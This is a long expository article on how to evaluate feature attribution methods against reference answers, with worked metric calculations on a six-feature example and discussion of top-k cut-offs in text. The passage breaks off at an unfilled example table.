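# Coarse-grained and fine-grained metrics for checking whether an explanation finds the right features

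## Attribution maps and the answers they are checked against

A feature attribution is a list of numbers that measure how much each input of a machine-learning model mattered to one of the model's outputs. The inputs, called features, can be entries on a loan form, words in a review or pixels in a photograph. For pixels, the numbers usually appear as a heat map laid over the picture, hence the name attribution map. People use attributions to learn what a model relies on when they cannot tell from its internal weights, which number in the millions or billions in a large network. A hospital, for instance, may want to check that a network for spotting cancer responds to tissue and not to the date stamp that one clinic prints in the corner of its scans.

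Dozens of methods produce such lists, and they often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where identical orderings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Deciding which method to trust requires a reference answer, meaning the correct attribution or the nearest thing to it, and a metric that scores each method against it. The choice of reference answer and metric can change which method scores best.

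### What the methods compute

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with a weighted sum: 0.5 points for every 10,000 of yearly income, minus 0.8 for every missed payment, plus 0.1 for every year at the current address. An applicant earns 40,000, has missed two payments and has lived at her address for three years. Her score is 2.0 − 1.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. The bank lends only to applicants who score at least 1.0, so it turns her down. The average applicant, with an income of 50,000, 0.5 missed payments and six years at one address, scores 2.7.

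| Feature | Her value | Average value | Gradient | Input times gradient | Contribution relative to the average applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (tens of thousands) | 4 | 5 | +0.5 | +2.0 | −0.5 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Years at address | 3 | 6 | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The last three columns are all attributions, and none contains an error. Missed payments matter most under the gradient. Income matters most under input times gradient, where it counts in her favour. Income counts against her when she is compared with the average applicant, because she earns less than most applicants.

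The plain gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, class it as a measure of sensitivity, which makes it unsuitable for measuring how much a feature contributed to a particular prediction. It can also be close to zero for a feature that mattered. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), whose output rises from 0 to 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, although its slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. Two variants of the gradient are common for images. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals as it moves backwards through the network.

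Input times gradient multiplies each feature's slope by the feature's value. This recovers every term of a weighted sum exactly, but the slope of a curved function can fall to nearly zero, which makes the attribution nearly zero too.

Integrated Gradients repairs that fault with a baseline, an input chosen to stand for the absence of information, such as a black image or the average applicant. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance that each feature has travelled:

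$$A_i = \int_0^1 g_i\big((1-t)\,x' + t\,x\big)\,dt \;\times\; (x_i - x'_i)$$

Here A_i is the attribution of feature i, g_i is the slope of the output f with respect to that feature, and t runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the input x. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the feature in the example above gets the full 0.993. However, the attributions depend on the baseline. If a model multiplies two features, both equal to 1, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.5 from a baseline of (0, 0). It gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 from a baseline of (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey accept both results as answers to different questions.

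SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A feature's score is the average change in the model's output when that feature is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. Occlusion is a cruder method that covers one feature, or one patch of an image, and records how far the output falls. On the loan model, both methods reproduce the last column of the table if missing features are replaced with their average values. Their results differ once features interact. In the multiplication example with a zero baseline, SHAP gives each feature half the credit, while occlusion gives each the full 1 because covering either one makes the product zero.

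LIME makes many copies of the input with different parts switched off, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of that sum are the attribution. Grad-CAM applies to image networks built from convolutional layers, which scan a picture for local patterns. It takes the pattern maps from one convolutional layer, usually the last, weights each map by its average gradient, adds them up and keeps only the positive part. These maps are much smaller than the input image, so the result has to be stretched to fit and shows regions more than individual pixels.

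### Where a reference answer comes from

The most obvious source of reference answers is people. They outline the bird in a photograph or underline the words that make a review hostile, and researchers count an attribution as good if it falls on the marked pixels or words. *IG2* (2024), which proposes a variant of Integrated Gradients, does this by treating each pixel's attribution as a prediction of whether the pixel lies inside the annotated area. For its face images, the annotations came from a network trained to divide a face into parts, so even this kind of reference answer can involve people only indirectly.

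Human marks have the great advantage of being available for real photographs and real models, but they record what a person would look at. Agreement with people is called plausibility, agreement with what the model does is called faithfulness, and a map can have one without the other. If the cancer network reads the date stamp, a map that highlights the tumour will match the doctor's outline but misdescribe the network, while a map that highlights the stamp will be correct but score zero against the outline. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, conclude that a good match with human judgement supports plausibility only. They raise the same doubt about SmoothGrad, whose maps are cleaner and easier to read than raw gradients, because nobody has shown that a correct map ought to be smooth. Sarpong and Commey report that, in text,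 methods that do well on tests of the model's own behaviour often miss the words that human annotators marked as evidence. That result alone does not show whether the methods failed or the model was using other words.

Researchers can get a reference answer closer to what the model uses by adding a feature to the data, such as a watermark, and making it predict the label. But a trained model may ignore the watermark if something else in the picture also predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues therefore change the labels too. In a task with two classes, they keep each original label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so that no model can expect to exceed an accuracy of max(r, 1 − r) from the original content. At r = 0.5, the original content does not help predict the label. They then stamp the watermark on every picture in one class and on none in the other. A network that now scores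 far above chance must be using the watermark or its absence. If one class has a mark at the top edge and the other has one at the bottom, a model may decide by finding no mark at the top, so the reference answer has to include both edges.

They trained 100 networks in this way on pairs of similar bird species, using blurring, changes of brightness or hue, pixel noise or a watermark as the planted evidence. Seventy per cent of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and for those, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen in the altered region. None of the five methods they tested consistently put it there. SHAP did best. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of its attribution there, compared with about 40% for a map of random numbers.

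With tables of numbers, a researcher can go further and generate the outcome from a known formula. Koenen and Wright, for instance, add three features, the square of a fourth, and some noise, then train a network on 2,000 such cases. The formula determines each feature's effect in every case, but the network only approximates the formula.

The remaining source, *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev, 2023), sets the weights of an image network by hand instead of training it. The early layers detect small patterns, and the later layers combine them by rules such as "this pattern and that one" or "neither of these". Because Brandt and colleagues know what every weight does, they can trace the influence of each pixel back from the output and write down a positive or negative value for it. They acknowledge that this makes the network less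 realistic.

Even then, the designers of a reference must decide whether it should contain the pixels that pushed the true class's score up or down, those that would have done so had they been different, or those that bear on some other class. Brandt and colleagues chose the first, and concede that some methods aim to highlight something else. When an "or" rule has two active inputs, they divide the influence between the inputs. Both choices are sensible, but they are conventions that a good method might not share.

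### Masks, graded references, and two kinds of metric

Human outlines and planted watermarks yield a mask, which marks each feature as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). The hand-built network and the known formula yield a graded reference, which gives every feature a signed value. A graded reference can always be turned into a mask by applying a cut-off, and Brandt and colleagues do this whenever an older metric requires it, but a mask can't be turned into a graded reference. They point out that an animal classifier may well rely more on the face than on the tail, while an outline of the whole animal marks both as 1.

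The loan example shows how much information a mask leaves out. Take the input-times-gradient column as the reference: +2.0 for income, −1.6 for missed payments and +0.3 for years at address. Suppose the mask marks the first two features as relevant and the third as irrelevant. An explanation that assigns −2.0 to income and +1.6 to missed payments implies that the applicant's income hurt her application and her missed payments helped it. If the metric uses absolute values, as many do, this explanation matches the mask perfectly. So would one that made missed payments ten times as important as income. A mask can be used to check whether an explanation found the right features, and perhaps how much weight it gave to the wrong ones, but not how the relevant features rank or the direction of their effects.

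The loss also occurs outside invented examples. In the hand-built network, an unsigned mask would have merged pixels that raised the score of the true class with pixels that lowered it. SmoothGrad's precision (roughly, the share of highlighted pixels that should have been highlighted) was about 0.70 on the first group and 0.47 on the second.

Names for these scores vary from paper to paper, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) criticizes the whole field for the same inconsistency. Here, a coarse-grained metric depends only on how well the explanation separates relevant features from irrelevant ones. Examples are the overlap between the top few features and the reference set, the area under the ROC curve, and the F1 score against a mask. A fine-grained metric compares the explanation with the reference feature by feature, in rank, sign or size.

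Rank agreement, a correlation between the two full orderings, lies between the coarsest and finest metrics. It measures the order of the relevant features, which no coarse-grained metric does, but ignores the sizes of their attributions. For the loan applicant, the reference order from highest to lowest is income, address, missed payments. An explanation that gives income +9.0, address +0.3 and missed payments −0.1 has the same order, so it gets a perfect score even though it makes missed payments negligible. If the features are ranked by absolute size instead, the agreement is no longer perfect, because missed payments should come second and this explanation puts them last. Noise mass, the share of total absolute attribution that falls on irrelevant features, is also hard to classify because it uses the sizes in the explanation but needs only a mask to compare them with.

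### When there is no reference answer

For most models in use, nobody has a reference answer, so researchers fall back on removal scores. They delete features from the input in order of attribution, highest first, and measure how fast the model's output drops, or insert them into a blank or blurred input and measure how fast it rises. Subhash and colleagues' survey covers versions that test a fixed set of top features, versions that test the order, and versions that test whether each attribution value equals the actual change in the output. These run roughly from coarse to fine. Removal scores can be computed from the model alone, but an input with features removed may be unlike anything the model was built for, and one feature can stand in for another. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that responds if either of two features is active. When both are active, removing one changes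 nothing, so the score treats whichever is removed first as unimportant. Retraining the model after each removal deals with the unfamiliar inputs, but the new model may reach the same accuracy by using a different feature. Removal scores also agree poorly with one another. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) found low correlations between metrics, and scores that varied strongly between datasets. Brandt and colleagues were able to compare removal scores with a known answer. Across fourteen methods, the insertion score ranged only from 0.83 to 0.95, while F1 against the reference ranged from 0.02 to 0.85. RISE, which averages the model's output over many random masks, scored slightly higher than Integrated Gradients on insertion (0.94 against 0.92) but far lower on F1 (0.03 against 0.85), although its maps looked shifted for a reason that Brandt and colleagues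 could not find.

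## Each metric computed on six features

An attribution map has too many pixels to trace by hand why two metrics score it differently, but with six features each score takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose a model's output depends on features 1, 2 and 3 but not on 4, 5 and 6, and two methods produce explanations A and B of that output.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Feature 6 |
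|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Explanation A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Explanation B | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.04 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Explanation A places the three relevant features above the rest, but in reverse order, and it gives feature 3 the wrong sign. Explanation B has features 1 and 2 exactly right, but it underrates feature 3 so much that feature 4, which did nothing, ranks slightly higher (0.05 against 0.04). A is better for users who only want to know which inputs to inspect, while B is better for learning what each input did. Many users want both. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 21 called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation, 19 paid close attention to the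 signs, and 18 to the order.

In the formulas below, a_i is the value an explanation gives to feature i, r_i is the reference value, d = 6 is the number of features, and M is the set of m = 3 relevant features. Orderings use absolute values unless noted otherwise.

### Scores that need only a mask

Top-k overlap counts how many of the explanation's k highest features are also among the reference's k highest:

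$$\text{overlap}_k = \frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(r)|}{k}$$

T_k(a) is the set of k features with the largest |a_i|. With k = 3, A's set is {3, 2, 1}, which matches the reference, so A scores 3/3 = 1.00. B's set is {1, 2, 4}, so B scores 2/3 = 0.67. Krishna and colleagues call this score feature agreement and use it to compare two explanations with each other. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), Arras, Osman and Samek set k to the number of relevant pixels and call the result relevance rank accuracy.

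Mask F1 treats the explanation as a search result. If H is the set of highlighted features, precision P is the share of H that is relevant, and recall R is the share of the relevant features that H contains:

$$P = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H|}, \qquad R = \frac{|H \cap M|}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

With the top three features highlighted, A has an F1 of 1.00. B has a precision and recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.67. When H has as many members as M, precision, recall, F1 and top-k overlap are all equal. They differ at other cut-offs. With two features highlighted, A and B both have a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so both have an F1 of 0.80. With four, both have an F1 of 0.86. A has a higher F1 than B only at a cut-off of three. On top-2 overlap with the graded reference, B instead scores higher, with 1.00 against A's 0.50, because the reference's top two features are 1 and 2. *AttributionLab*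 (2023) adapts precision, recall and F1 to continuous attribution values.

The pointing game is the coarsest of these metrics. It is 1 if the highest-ranked feature is relevant and 0 otherwise. A's highest-ranked feature is feature 3 and B's is feature 1, so both score 1, even though feature 3 is the least important of the relevant features.

AUROC removes the need to choose a cut-off. Lower the cut-off from the top of the list to the bottom, and plot the share of relevant features above it against the share of irrelevant features above it. For B the curve climbs to 2/3 as features 1 and 2 come in, moves right by 1/3 when feature 4 comes in, climbs to 1 with feature 3, and then runs to the right-hand edge. The area underneath is 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1 = 8/9. That area equals the chance that a randomly drawn relevant feature outranks a randomly drawn irrelevant one, for which *On the Geometry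 of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof. The idea is to take each relevant feature, find the share of irrelevant features below it, and average those shares. On a finite list this amounts to counting pairs:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{m(d-m)} \sum_{i \in M} \sum_{j \notin M} \Big( \mathbf{1}[|a_i| > |a_j|] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[|a_i| = |a_j|] \Big)$$

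There are 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. A orders all nine correctly, so its AUROC is 1.00. B misorders only the pair of features 3 and 4, so its AUROC is 8/9 = 0.89.

The half point for ties has no effect here, but it would if an explanation gave feature 1 the value 1 and every other feature 0. The AUROC would then be (3 + 1.5 + 1.5)/9 = 0.67. The top-3 overlap could range from 0.33 to 1.00, depending on which two zero-valued features the software picked. The same problem occurs in the tabular tasks below.

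Average precision walks down the list and records the precision each time it meets a relevant feature. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, writes it as

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{i}{n_i}$$

where n_i is the rank of the i-th relevant feature. A has relevant features at ranks 1, 2 and 3, so its score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3)/3 = 1.00. B has them at ranks 1, 2 and 4, so its score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4)/3 = 0.92. Not all software computes exactly this. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, describes a package for scoring explanations of time series, and the code in its documentation, xaitimesynth's *Metrics*, joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines. That gives B 0.96.

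AUROC and average precision are close relatives. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves a theorem that expresses both through the same quantity. For each relevant feature i, let FPR_i be the share of irrelevant features ranked above it, and let s_i be the share of all features ranked at or above it. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in M} \text{FPR}_i, \qquad \text{AP} = 1 - \Big(1 - \frac{m}{d}\Big)\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in M} \frac{\text{FPR}_i}{s_i}$$

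In B, feature 3 is the only relevant feature ranked below an irrelevant one, with FPR = 1/3 and s = 4/6. The formulas give an AUROC of 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 and an average precision of 1 − 1/2 × 1/6 = 0.92, as before. Because average precision divides by s_i, a mistake near the top of the list lowers it more than one further down. For example, one explanation might rank an irrelevant feature first and then all three relevant ones, while another ranks two relevant features first and the third last. Both put three of the nine relevant–irrelevant pairs in the wrong order, so both have an AUROC of 0.67, but the first has an average precision of 0.64 and the second 0.83.

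The gap widens when relevant features are rare. Suppose 100 of an image's 10,000 pixels are relevant, and an explanation ranks 100 irrelevant pixels first, the relevant ones next, and the rest below. Each relevant pixel still outranks 9,800 of the 9,900 irrelevant ones, so AUROC is 0.99. Average precision is 0.31, and the top-100 overlap is zero. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to scoring image analysis, shows a similar simulated case with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) reports average precision next to AUROC because human annotators may mark only a few words of a text as evidence.

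Noise mass, the last score that needs only a mask, uses the sizes of the attributions and not just their order:

$$\text{noise mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \notin M} |a_i|}{\sum_{i} |a_i|}$$

A spreads 0.15 of its total of 0.75 over irrelevant features, a share of 0.20. B spends 0.05 of 0.89 on them, a share of 0.06. Lower is better, so B scores better, even though the same mask favoured A. B misranked feature 4 but gave it very little weight, while A made no ranking mistakes but gave some weight to every irrelevant feature. Arras and colleagues report the complement, the share that falls inside the mask, as relevance mass accuracy. Their maps start with three values per pixel, one for each colour, and they tried ten ways of merging these into one non-negative number. For each method and metric, they report the result from whichever way scored best.

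### Scores that need a graded reference

Sign agreement is the share of relevant features whose direction the explanation has right:

$$\text{sign agreement} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in M} \mathbf{1}[\operatorname{sign}(a_i) = \operatorname{sign}(r_i)]$$

B gets 3/3, and A gets 2/3 because it gives feature 3 a positive sign. Krishna and colleagues use a stricter version, which counts a feature only if it is also in the top k of both lists. B then loses credit for feature 3, which it ranks fourth, so both explanations score 2/3.

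Spearman's correlation compares the two full orderings. Replace each value by its rank, give tied features the average of the ranks they occupy, and correlate the ranks u of the explanation with the ranks v of the reference:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)(v_i - \bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)^2 \, \sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}}$$

The reference ranks are 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5. A's ranks are 3, 2, 1, 5, 5, 5, and B's are 1, 2, 4, 3, 5.5, 5.5. Every list has a mean of 3.5. For A, the numerator is 11.5 and the denominator is √(15.5 × 15.5), which gives 0.74. For B, the numerator is 13.5 and the denominator is √(17 × 15.5), which gives 0.83.

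That lead depends on the choice of rank statistic. *RankingSHAP* (2024), which explains search rankings, adds up the absolute differences between ranks, a measure known as Spearman's footrule. When the features here are ranked by absolute value, A's differences are 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 and B's are 1 + 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 4, so they tie. A second version that *RankingSHAP* proposes covers only the reference's top three features, which gives 4 for A and 1 for B. Pairwise rank agreement, one of the scores that Krishna and colleagues define, is the share of all feature pairs that are in the same order in both lists. It is 12 out of 15 for both explanations. Ranking by signed value separates them much further, with a Spearman's correlation of 0.95 for B and −0.03 for A, because feature 3 is last in the reference and first in A.

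Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow in six-dimensional space and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, r) = \frac{\sum_i a_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}$$

The reference has length √0.38 = 0.616. For A, the numerator is 0.05 + 0.06 − 0.06 = 0.05 and the length is √0.1475 = 0.384, so the cosine is 0.05/0.237 = 0.21. For B, the numerator is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.008 = 0.348 and the length is √0.3441 = 0.587, so the cosine is 0.348/0.362 = 0.96. Pearson's correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each list's own mean. It is −0.19 for A and 0.97 for B.

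Mean squared error compares the values directly:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{d} \sum_i (a_i - r_i)^2$$

A's squared errors are 0.16, 0.01 and 0.25 for three features and 0.0025 for each of the other three. They add up to 0.4275, so A's mean squared error is 0.4275/6 ≈ 0.071. B's squared errors are 0.0256 for feature 3, 0.0025 for feature 4 and zero for the rest, so its mean squared error is 0.0281/6 ≈ 0.005.

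Squared error is also easy to compute against a mask, and Baer's package offers this, but it can rank a correct explanation below incorrect ones. The true attribution of feature 1 is 0.5, and the mask has a 1 there. Measured against its own mask, the reference has an error of 0.36, which is worse than A's 0.32 and B's 0.30. Taking absolute values first gives the reference the lowest error of the three, but at 0.23 it is still far from zero. An explanation would have to give all three relevant features the same weight to get a perfect score.

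### What each score ignores

The next table shows the scores of A and B again, followed by those of three altered copies of B. The first copy multiplies every value by ten, the second cubes every value, and the third reverses every sign. The last column gives the expected score of a random explanation.

| Metric | A | B | B times ten | B cubed | B with signs reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
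| Top-3 overlap | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Mask F1 (top three) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Pointing game | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.645 |
| Noise mass (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0/3 | 0.50 |
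| Spearman (absolute values) | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | −0.96 | 0 |
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.071 | 0.005 | 4.64 | 0.043 | 0.237 | none |

Multiplying B's values by ten changes only the mean squared error, which rises to (20.25 + 7.29 + 0.04 + 0.25)/6 = 4.64. B is now about 65 times worse than A on that metric, although a reader learns the same things about the model from it as before. If the values should add up to the change in the model's output, an explanation ten times too large is wrong. If they come from methods with different units, the error mostly reflects the difference in units. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 considered the values from different methods not directly comparable. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues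 (2023) preferred correlations to squared or absolute error because some methods constrain the sum of their attributions and others do not.

Cosine similarity is, in effect, squared error with the scale taken out. If each explanation may first be multiplied by whatever constant suits it best, the remaining error is

$$\min_c \frac{1}{d}\sum_i (c\,a_i - r_i)^2 = \frac{\sum_i r_i^2}{d}\,\big(1 - \cos^2(a, r)\big)$$

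This is 0.061 for A and 0.005 for B, so A's errors are hardly a matter of scale at all.

A check can also depend on scale without testing individual features. One listed by Sarpong and Commey compares the sum of all attributions with the change in the model's output from the baseline. If that change is 0.6, which is the sum of the reference values, A's sum is off by 0.15 and B's by 0.21. A does better because its large errors on features 1 and 3 mostly cancel. Integrated Gradients always passes this check.

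Cubing exaggerates differences in size but preserves sign and order, so scores that depend only on order do not change. This property of AUROC is familiar from research on eye movements, where maps predict where people will look in a picture. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) points out that any order-preserving transformation leaves AUROC unchanged, and that low values in the wrong places hardly lower it as long as high values are in the right ones. But cubing A cuts its noise mass from 0.20 to 0.01, lower than that of the original B, without changing the ranking of its features. A method can therefore improve its noise mass just by sharpening the contrast of its maps.

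Reversing every sign in B makes it wrong about the direction of every effect, but seven of the ten scores stay the same. Schwarzschild and colleagues show two explanations with identical absolute values whose Spearman correlation is 1.00 and whose Pearson correlation is −0.83.

Ranking signed values instead of absolute values creates a new error with a mask. In the reference, feature 3 has the value −0.2, so a signed ranking places it below three features that had no effect, and the correct answer gets an AUROC of only 0.67. B's AUROC also drops, from 0.89 to 0.67. The xaitimesynth code ranks signed values, so users who want negative evidence to count as relevant have to take absolute values themselves. Its mass accuracy also uses signed values, so positive and negative values cancel in the total. If an explanation copied the reference but gave feature 4 a value of −0.5, the share inside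 the mask would be 0.6/0.1 = 6, although it should be at most 1.

A's perfect scores show the same limit of masks as the loan example. A could give features 1, 2 and 3 any magnitudes above 0.05, in any order and with any signs, and its overlap, F1, AUROC and average precision would all remain 1.00. Noise mass has the same limit because moving weight from one relevant feature to another changes neither of its sums.

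### Chance levels

Interpreting a score of 0.67 requires knowing what a random ordering would score. For top-k overlap, each of the k chosen features has a probability of k/d of being in the reference set, so the expected overlap is k/d, here 3/6 = 0.50. B found two of the three reference features, while a random ordering would find 1.5 on average. With 10,000 pixels and k = 100, the expected overlap is only 0.01, so a score of 0.67 would be far above chance. For the pointing game, the chance level is m/d. A random explanation puts an expected (d − m)/d of its mass on irrelevant features.

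AUROC has a chance level of 0.5 however many features are relevant, so scores are easy to compare across datasets and failures below chance are easy to spot. Ferreira and colleagues scored a text classifier's attention weights, which determine how much its top layer draws on each word, against the words that counted as evidence in short film reviews. The AUROC was 0.36, so the evidence tended to rank below the other words.

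For average precision, the usual chance level is the share of relevant features, m/d. Bestgen shows that this is only an approximation, and a poor one for short lists. With two relevant items out of five, averaging over all ten possible arrangements gives 0.593, not 0.40. The exact expectation can be written as

$$E[\text{AP}] = \frac{1}{d}\Big[H_d + \frac{m-1}{d-1}\,(d - H_d)\Big], \qquad H_d = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d}$$

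For three relevant features out of six, H_d is 2.45 and the expectation is 0.645. As the list grows, H_d/d shrinks towards zero and the formula approaches m/d. Bestgen found that the two differed by less than 0.01 once a list had 600 items, so m/d is a good approximation for images but not for a table with only a few columns. xaitimesynth can rescale scores by subtracting the chance level c and dividing by 1 − c, so that a chance-level score becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. B's average precision becomes 0.83 with c = 0.5, and 0.77 with the exact value of 0.645. The second figure is almost the same as B's rescaled AUROC of 0.78.

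Spearman's correlation averages zero over random orderings, and so does cosine similarity if positive and negative values are equally likely. But many methods return only positive values, and the fair comparison for them is a flat map that gives every feature the same positive value. The flat map has a cosine of 0.6/1.51 = 0.40 with the reference, nearly twice A's 0.21. It also gets two of the three signs right, as A does, because two of the three relevant features are positive. Mean squared error has no chance level, since the values in a random explanation can be of any size, but an explanation of six zeros has an error of 0.38/6 = 0.063, which is lower than A's 0.071.

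### Names with more than one meaning

"Area under the curve" can refer to the ROC curve, which compares an explanation with a mask, or to a removal curve, which plots the model's output as features are removed. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, give pixel-flipping as an example of a removal score that returns an area. They used it and a second score, which correlates attributions with changes in the output, to evaluate three methods for explaining a network that recognizes digits. The plain gradient ranked first on one score and last on the other.

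The two areas can also rank A and B differently on the six features. Suppose that the model's output is the sum of the reference values, 0.6, and that removing a feature subtracts its value. Removing features in A's order takes the output from 0.6 to 0.8, then to 0.5, then to 0, where it stays. B's order takes it from 0.6 to 0.1, −0.2, −0.2 and 0. If each removal covers one sixth of the horizontal axis and straight lines join the points, the areas are 0.27 for A and 0.00 for B. A lower area is better because the output should drop quickly, so B ranks first. On the ROC curve a higher area is better, and A ranks first with 1.00 to B's 0.89. The removal curve is also an imperfect measure, since the reference's own order has an area of 0.03, slightly worse than B's. B scores better because it removes the negative feature 3 one step later, which keeps the output low for longer.

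Even the term "ROC-AUC" is ambiguous. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) defines a removal score that measures how much masking the top features hurts a model's predictions, and allows ROC-AUC in place of accuracy. That ROC curve shows how well the model separates its classes, not how well the explanation separates the right features from the rest.

"F1 on masked features" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean the mask F1 above, where a mask is the reference answer and higher is better. It may also mean the model's F1 on its own task after features are blanked out, where a lower score favours the explanation. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) uses the second sense for a network that predicts film genres from posters and plot summaries. The network's F1 was 0.679 on intact inputs. It fell to 0.560 when the researchers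 blanked out the combinations of image patches and words that their method ranked highest, and to 0.570 when they blanked out random combinations from the same pool of important features. The relevant result is the small difference between those two drops, and neither score measures agreement with a reference answer.

Both kinds of score can appear in one paper. Ferreira and colleagues use F1 to measure how well the classifier tells positive reviews from negative ones, and AUROC, average precision and recall to evaluate the attributions. On the same film reviews, their baseline classifier had an F1 of 93% and its attention weights had an AUROC of 0.36.

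## Top-k overlap in text and images: the cut-off and small shifts

As in the six-feature example, top-k overlap ignores the size of an error, but it depends heavily on where the cut-off falls and, in images, on the exact position of each pixel. A text study from 2023 and an image study from 2024 show how large these effects are. Neither had a known correct explanation to compare against. The text study compared explanations with one another and with words that people had highlighted, and the image study compared explanations of the same picture before and after a slight change. High scores in these experiments therefore mean agreement or stability, and an explanation can have both and still be wrong about the model.

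### How many words to count

In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Inputs in their dataset, e-SNLI, have 5 to 113 tokens (words or pieces of words), averaging 21. For each test example they used, at least three people had highlighted the words that mattered most to the correct answer. The average was four highlighted words, give or take three. They tested six attribution methods: the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, each with and without multiplication by the input, plus LIME and a version of SHAP.

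Earlier studies had no common rule for choosing k. Kamp and colleagues list one study that used 1 and 2, one that used 6, and a comparison by Krishna and colleagues that used 11. Another study selected every word with an attribution above 0.1, although attributions tend to shrink as sentences get longer.

To measure the effect of k, they defined a score called agreement@k. Each word gets a relevance r(w), the share of the q methods that include it in their top k. The score is the average relevance of all words that at least one method selected:

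$$r(w) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\mathbf{1}[w \in T_k(A_j)], \qquad \text{agreement@}k = \frac{\sum_w r(w)}{|\{w : r(w) > 0\}|}$$

T_k(A_j) is the set of top k words for method A_j. Words that no method selected don't count, so agreement doesn't rise when every method ignores "the". Suppose two methods each select four words and have two in common. The two shared words have a relevance of 1 and the other four have 0.5, so the average is 4/6 = 0.67, while plain top-4 overlap would be 0.50. With no words in common, the score would still be 0.50. For any pair of methods, the score equals (1 + J)/2, where J is the Jaccard index, the number of shared words divided by the number that either method selected. Differences between pairs are therefore half as large as on the Jaccard index.

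At a fixed k, SHAP and LIME agreed most, especially when k was small. Every pair that included Integrated Gradients or gradient times input was among those that agreed least, and the remaining pairs were in between. SHAP and LIME also matched the human highlights better than the gradient-based methods did. SHAP and LIME both work by changing the input, so their agreement may reflect this shared approach. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only between methods that share choices such as the baseline and how the input is perturbed, and these six methods do not.

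Agreement rose with k for the pairs in the two lower groups, but some of that rise is automatic, because every method selects every word once k reaches the length of the sentence. A fixed k also makes methods look more consistent on short sentences. Two random sets of four words share on average 80% of their members in a five-token input, 19% in a 21-token input and 4% in a 113-token input.

Kamp and colleagues' remedy is to let each method's scores determine k for each sentence. They treat the attributions as a line running from the first word to the last and select its peaks, meaning words that score higher than both neighbours and higher than the sentence average. Here is an invented example:

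| Two | dogs | chase | a | red | ball | outside | today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
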